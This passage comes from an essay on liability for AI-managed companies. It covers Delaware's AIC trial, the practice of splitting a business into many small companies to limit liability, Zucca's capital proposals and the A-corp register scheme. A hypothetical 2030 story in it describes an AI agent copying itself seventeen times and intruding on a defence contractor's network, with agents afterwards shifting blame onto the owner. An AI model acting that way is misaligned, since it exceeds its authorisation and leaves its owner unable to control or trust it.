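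The law professor Ann Lipton doubts that the shield would work as intended. Jenkins (2026) reports her view in *Alternative Entities* but has the opposite worry, asking why anyone would want to protect the owners of such a system at all.

The owner's duty to add capital could undo the shield. Suppose an AIC's assets must exceed its debts by more than 1 million dollars, and it has assets of 1.5 million and debts of 300,000. If it causes 10 million in damage, its debts rise to 10.3 million. Its assets would then have to exceed 11.3 million, so the owner would have to add more than 9.8 million. The draft lets the AIC's creditors enforce this duty. But another provision protects the owner from the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", and a court would have to decide which provision prevailed. The owner also remains liable for its own conduct, so a victim might argue that the owner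 was careless in choosing that agent.

Winning these arguments might not help the victim much. During the trial the owner has to be a company, and that company's owners have limited liability too. If the owner has few assets besides the AIC, the victim could collect very little of the 9.8 million from it. The committee could require applicants to prove that they have money of their own, and the application form already requires something similar.

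### States that refuse personhood to AI

By contrast, Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. The laws also deny legal personhood to animals and parts of the natural environment.

These laws may not affect a company like an AIC, because the legal person is the company and the AI system only manages it. None of these states objects to legal persons that are not human. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* argues, in discussing embryos, that Idaho and Utah cannot consistently tie personhood to genetics while recognising corporations as persons. A ban on AI personhood also does not stop someone from letting an AI agent run their ordinary LLC without ever checking what it does.

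Legislators in Ohio and Missouri proposed bills in 2025 that address AI-managed companies more directly, since they would also bar AI systems from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. But American courts usually decide questions about a company's management under the law of the state where it is registered. If Ohio's bill passed, an Ohio court would have to decide whether to make an exception and apply the ban to an AI-managed company registered in Delaware.

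### How splitting a company removes the reason for care

Every LLC limits its owners' liability, with good reason, since few people would invest in a bakery if they could lose their homes because its van hit someone. But an AI manager has no job or savings of its own to lose, so the incentive to prevent harm depends more on how much money the owner could lose, and owners can easily make that amount small.

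A business managed by an AI agent might have a 2 per cent chance of causing 10 million dollars of harm in a year. Spending 40,000 dollars on care, such as outside testing, would lower the chance to 1 per cent. The spending would be worthwhile for society as a whole, because it would prevent 0.01 × 10 million = 100,000 dollars of expected harm.

An owner with 5 million in the company can lose at most that amount. Testing saves it an expected 0.01 × 5 million = 50,000, which is more than the 40,000 the testing costs, so a purely self-interested owner will pay for it.

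Now the owner splits the same 5 million equally among 50 companies, all using the same agent. The company that does the harm has only 100,000 for its victims to collect. Care then saves the owner 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000, so it skips the testing. In expected dollars a year, the two arrangements compare like this:

| | One company, with care | 50 companies, without care |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 40,000 | 0 |
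| Damages the owner pays | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Harm without compensation | 50,000 | 198,000 |
| Total | 140,000 | 200,000 |

The owner gains $88,000 by splitting, and the victims lose $148,000. Delaware's annual tax would add $49,000 for the extra companies, so the split would still be profitable. The owner would pay for care only if each company had more than $4 million at stake, and a minimum that high would keep out most small businesses.

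Owners split their businesses into many companies to limit their liability long before AI. In a 1966 New York case, a taxi had run over a pedestrian. The taxi's owner had divided his fleet among ten corporations with two cabs each, and each cab had only the minimum insurance of $10,000. The state's highest court held that dividing the business this way did not by itself make the owner personally liable. He still needed drivers for every cab, whereas someone with an AI agent can run fifty companies with fifty copies of it.

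Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank models the problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Zucca treats personhood for AI as a grant of limited liability and asks when that grant is compatible with efficient care. Because owners can create AI entities at almost no cost, a capital requirement for each entity becomes ineffective, as it does for the fifty companies above.

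Many entities also run on the same model, so one defect can make them all fail together. If each of the fifty companies did 10 million of harm in the same week, the harm would total 500 million, with 5 million to pay for it. Insurers can cover house fires because only a few houses burn in any one month, but they could not spread the risk of a shared defect in this way. The model developer's care then matters most. Zucca finds that under present rules developers bear only a small fraction of the harm caused by defects in their models.

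Zucca compares this to securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and passes most of the risk to investors. The developer is like the lender and the victims are like the investors, except that the victims cannot price the risk they bear. Regulators make lenders keep at least 5 per cent of the risk so that they have some reason to check their loans. According to Zucca, a developer would have to bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model cannot pay, which is 9.9 million in the example, to take efficient care. If nobody can observe how much safety work the developer does, it would have to bear the whole harm.

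Rules based only on a company's chance of staying solvent can miss the worst cases. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5 per cent probability. Suppose a developer under a similar rule had only one serious risk, a defect with a 0.4 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The rule would require no capital for the disaster, because the developer would already have a 99.6 per cent chance of surviving. Lowering the chance of disaster to 0.1 per cent would make the public safer but would not reduce the capital the developer has to hold.

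Zucca would add up liability across all entities under common control, make developers liable for defects in their models, and require developers to hold capital to pay for the resulting harm. The first measure solves the problem in the worked example, because the owner would again have 5 million at stake and would pay for the testing. It does not address a defect shared by companies with fifty different owners, so the rules for developers are also necessary.

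Delaware's committee has to approve each test, so it could notice an applicant who wanted fifty AICs. This protection might not last, because Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to make the AIC permanent if the trial goes well, and forming one could then become as routine as forming an LLC.

### Hiding the owner or identifying the owner

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that legislators could make AI systems legal persons but should not. They feared that people would use such systems to escape the consequences of their own conduct, and that no one could hold the systems accountable if they violated people's rights.

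One of their examples is the International Tin Council, an organisation through which governments tried to support the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds to banks and metal traders. The creditors sued the member states, but Britain's House of Lords held that the states did not have to pay, because the council was a separate legal person. The example fits well, since the member states could easily have paid. But the banks had chosen to lend to the council and could have asked for guarantees. The danger is greater than the example suggests for victims who did not choose to deal with a company, such as a pedestrian hit by its van.

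Defenders of the Delaware plan reply that it makes AI agents easier to hold to account. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a registered entity gives courts "a defined target", keeps a record of what the agent did and has money to pay damages. They think a ban would fail and drive the business offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware committee that proposed the bill, points out that AI agents already make transactions and that no party is clearly accountable when something goes wrong.

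This is a good argument for a register but a much weaker one for a liability shield, because a court could find a registered owner just as easily if the owner were fully liable. Zeberkiewicz acknowledges that the shield is the incentive for companies to join the trial. Legislators may have to offer something in return for registration while it is voluntary, but they would not need to if they made it compulsory.

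In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) also want a register, and think that voluntary adoption would not be enough. They start with a story set in 2030, in which a man lets an AI agent speed up his home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI comes to his door because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the rest insist they followed his instructions.

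Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity a court would need to know. *Thin identity* links an AI system's actions to a human being. *Thick identity* picks out the AI agent as a lasting unit with stable goals, so that a penalty reaches the agent that did the harm. They propose to supply both through the *A-corp*, a company that humans own and AI systems run. An act legally counts as the A-corp's only if it carries a secure digital certificate. The human owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can give other agents narrower permissions, such as one to spend up to 50 dollars on network tests.

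The certificate provides thin identity by putting the owners on record. They could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Thick identity is supposed to develop without anyone designing it. AI agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp holds both. Its manager therefore has reason to share control only with agents whose goals match its own. A-corps that choose badly lose their resources and go out of business. Those that survive should behave like single agents and respond to fines as companies do.

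This neatly solves the problem of copies. It no longer matters which of two identical agents agreed to a contract, because the contract belongs to the A-corp whose certificate it carries. The claim about behaviour is less convincing. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps generally to obey the law, even if none of their agents cares about it, because paying damages would reduce their resources. A factory owner reasons the same way when comparing the expected fine for dumping waste with the profit from it. When the chance of getting caught is low, an A-corp that dumps waste will outcompete one that doesn't, so the selection process could favour companies that break the law.

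Splitting is a problem for A-corps as well. An AI manager with $100,000 at stake has as little reason to spend $40,000 on care as a human owner does. But a register showing who owned which A-corps would make it much easier for courts to add up liability across them, as Zucca proposes.

In *The Rights Monster* (November 2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre demand control by natural persons, a stricter condition than ownership. Bayern's company would clearly fail it. An A-corp, which has human owners but is run by AI systems, would probably fail too, as would an AIC whose manager acts without routine supervision. The advantage of such a rule is that somebody in the company could still refuse an illegal plan and could go to prison for approving it.

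Control is hard to define. If it means approving every decision, an agent that makes 4,000 decisions a day will either be hardly worth having or have a supervisor who approves them without reading them. If it means only being able to switch the agent off, Delaware already requires applicants to swear that they can. A workable rule might require a named person to approve large or dangerous actions and let the agent handle routine ones, such as reordering paper bags. That person would also need something to lose, because if she decides whether to spend the 40,000 on testing, and her employer has split itself into fifty companies, she will be under pressure to save the money.
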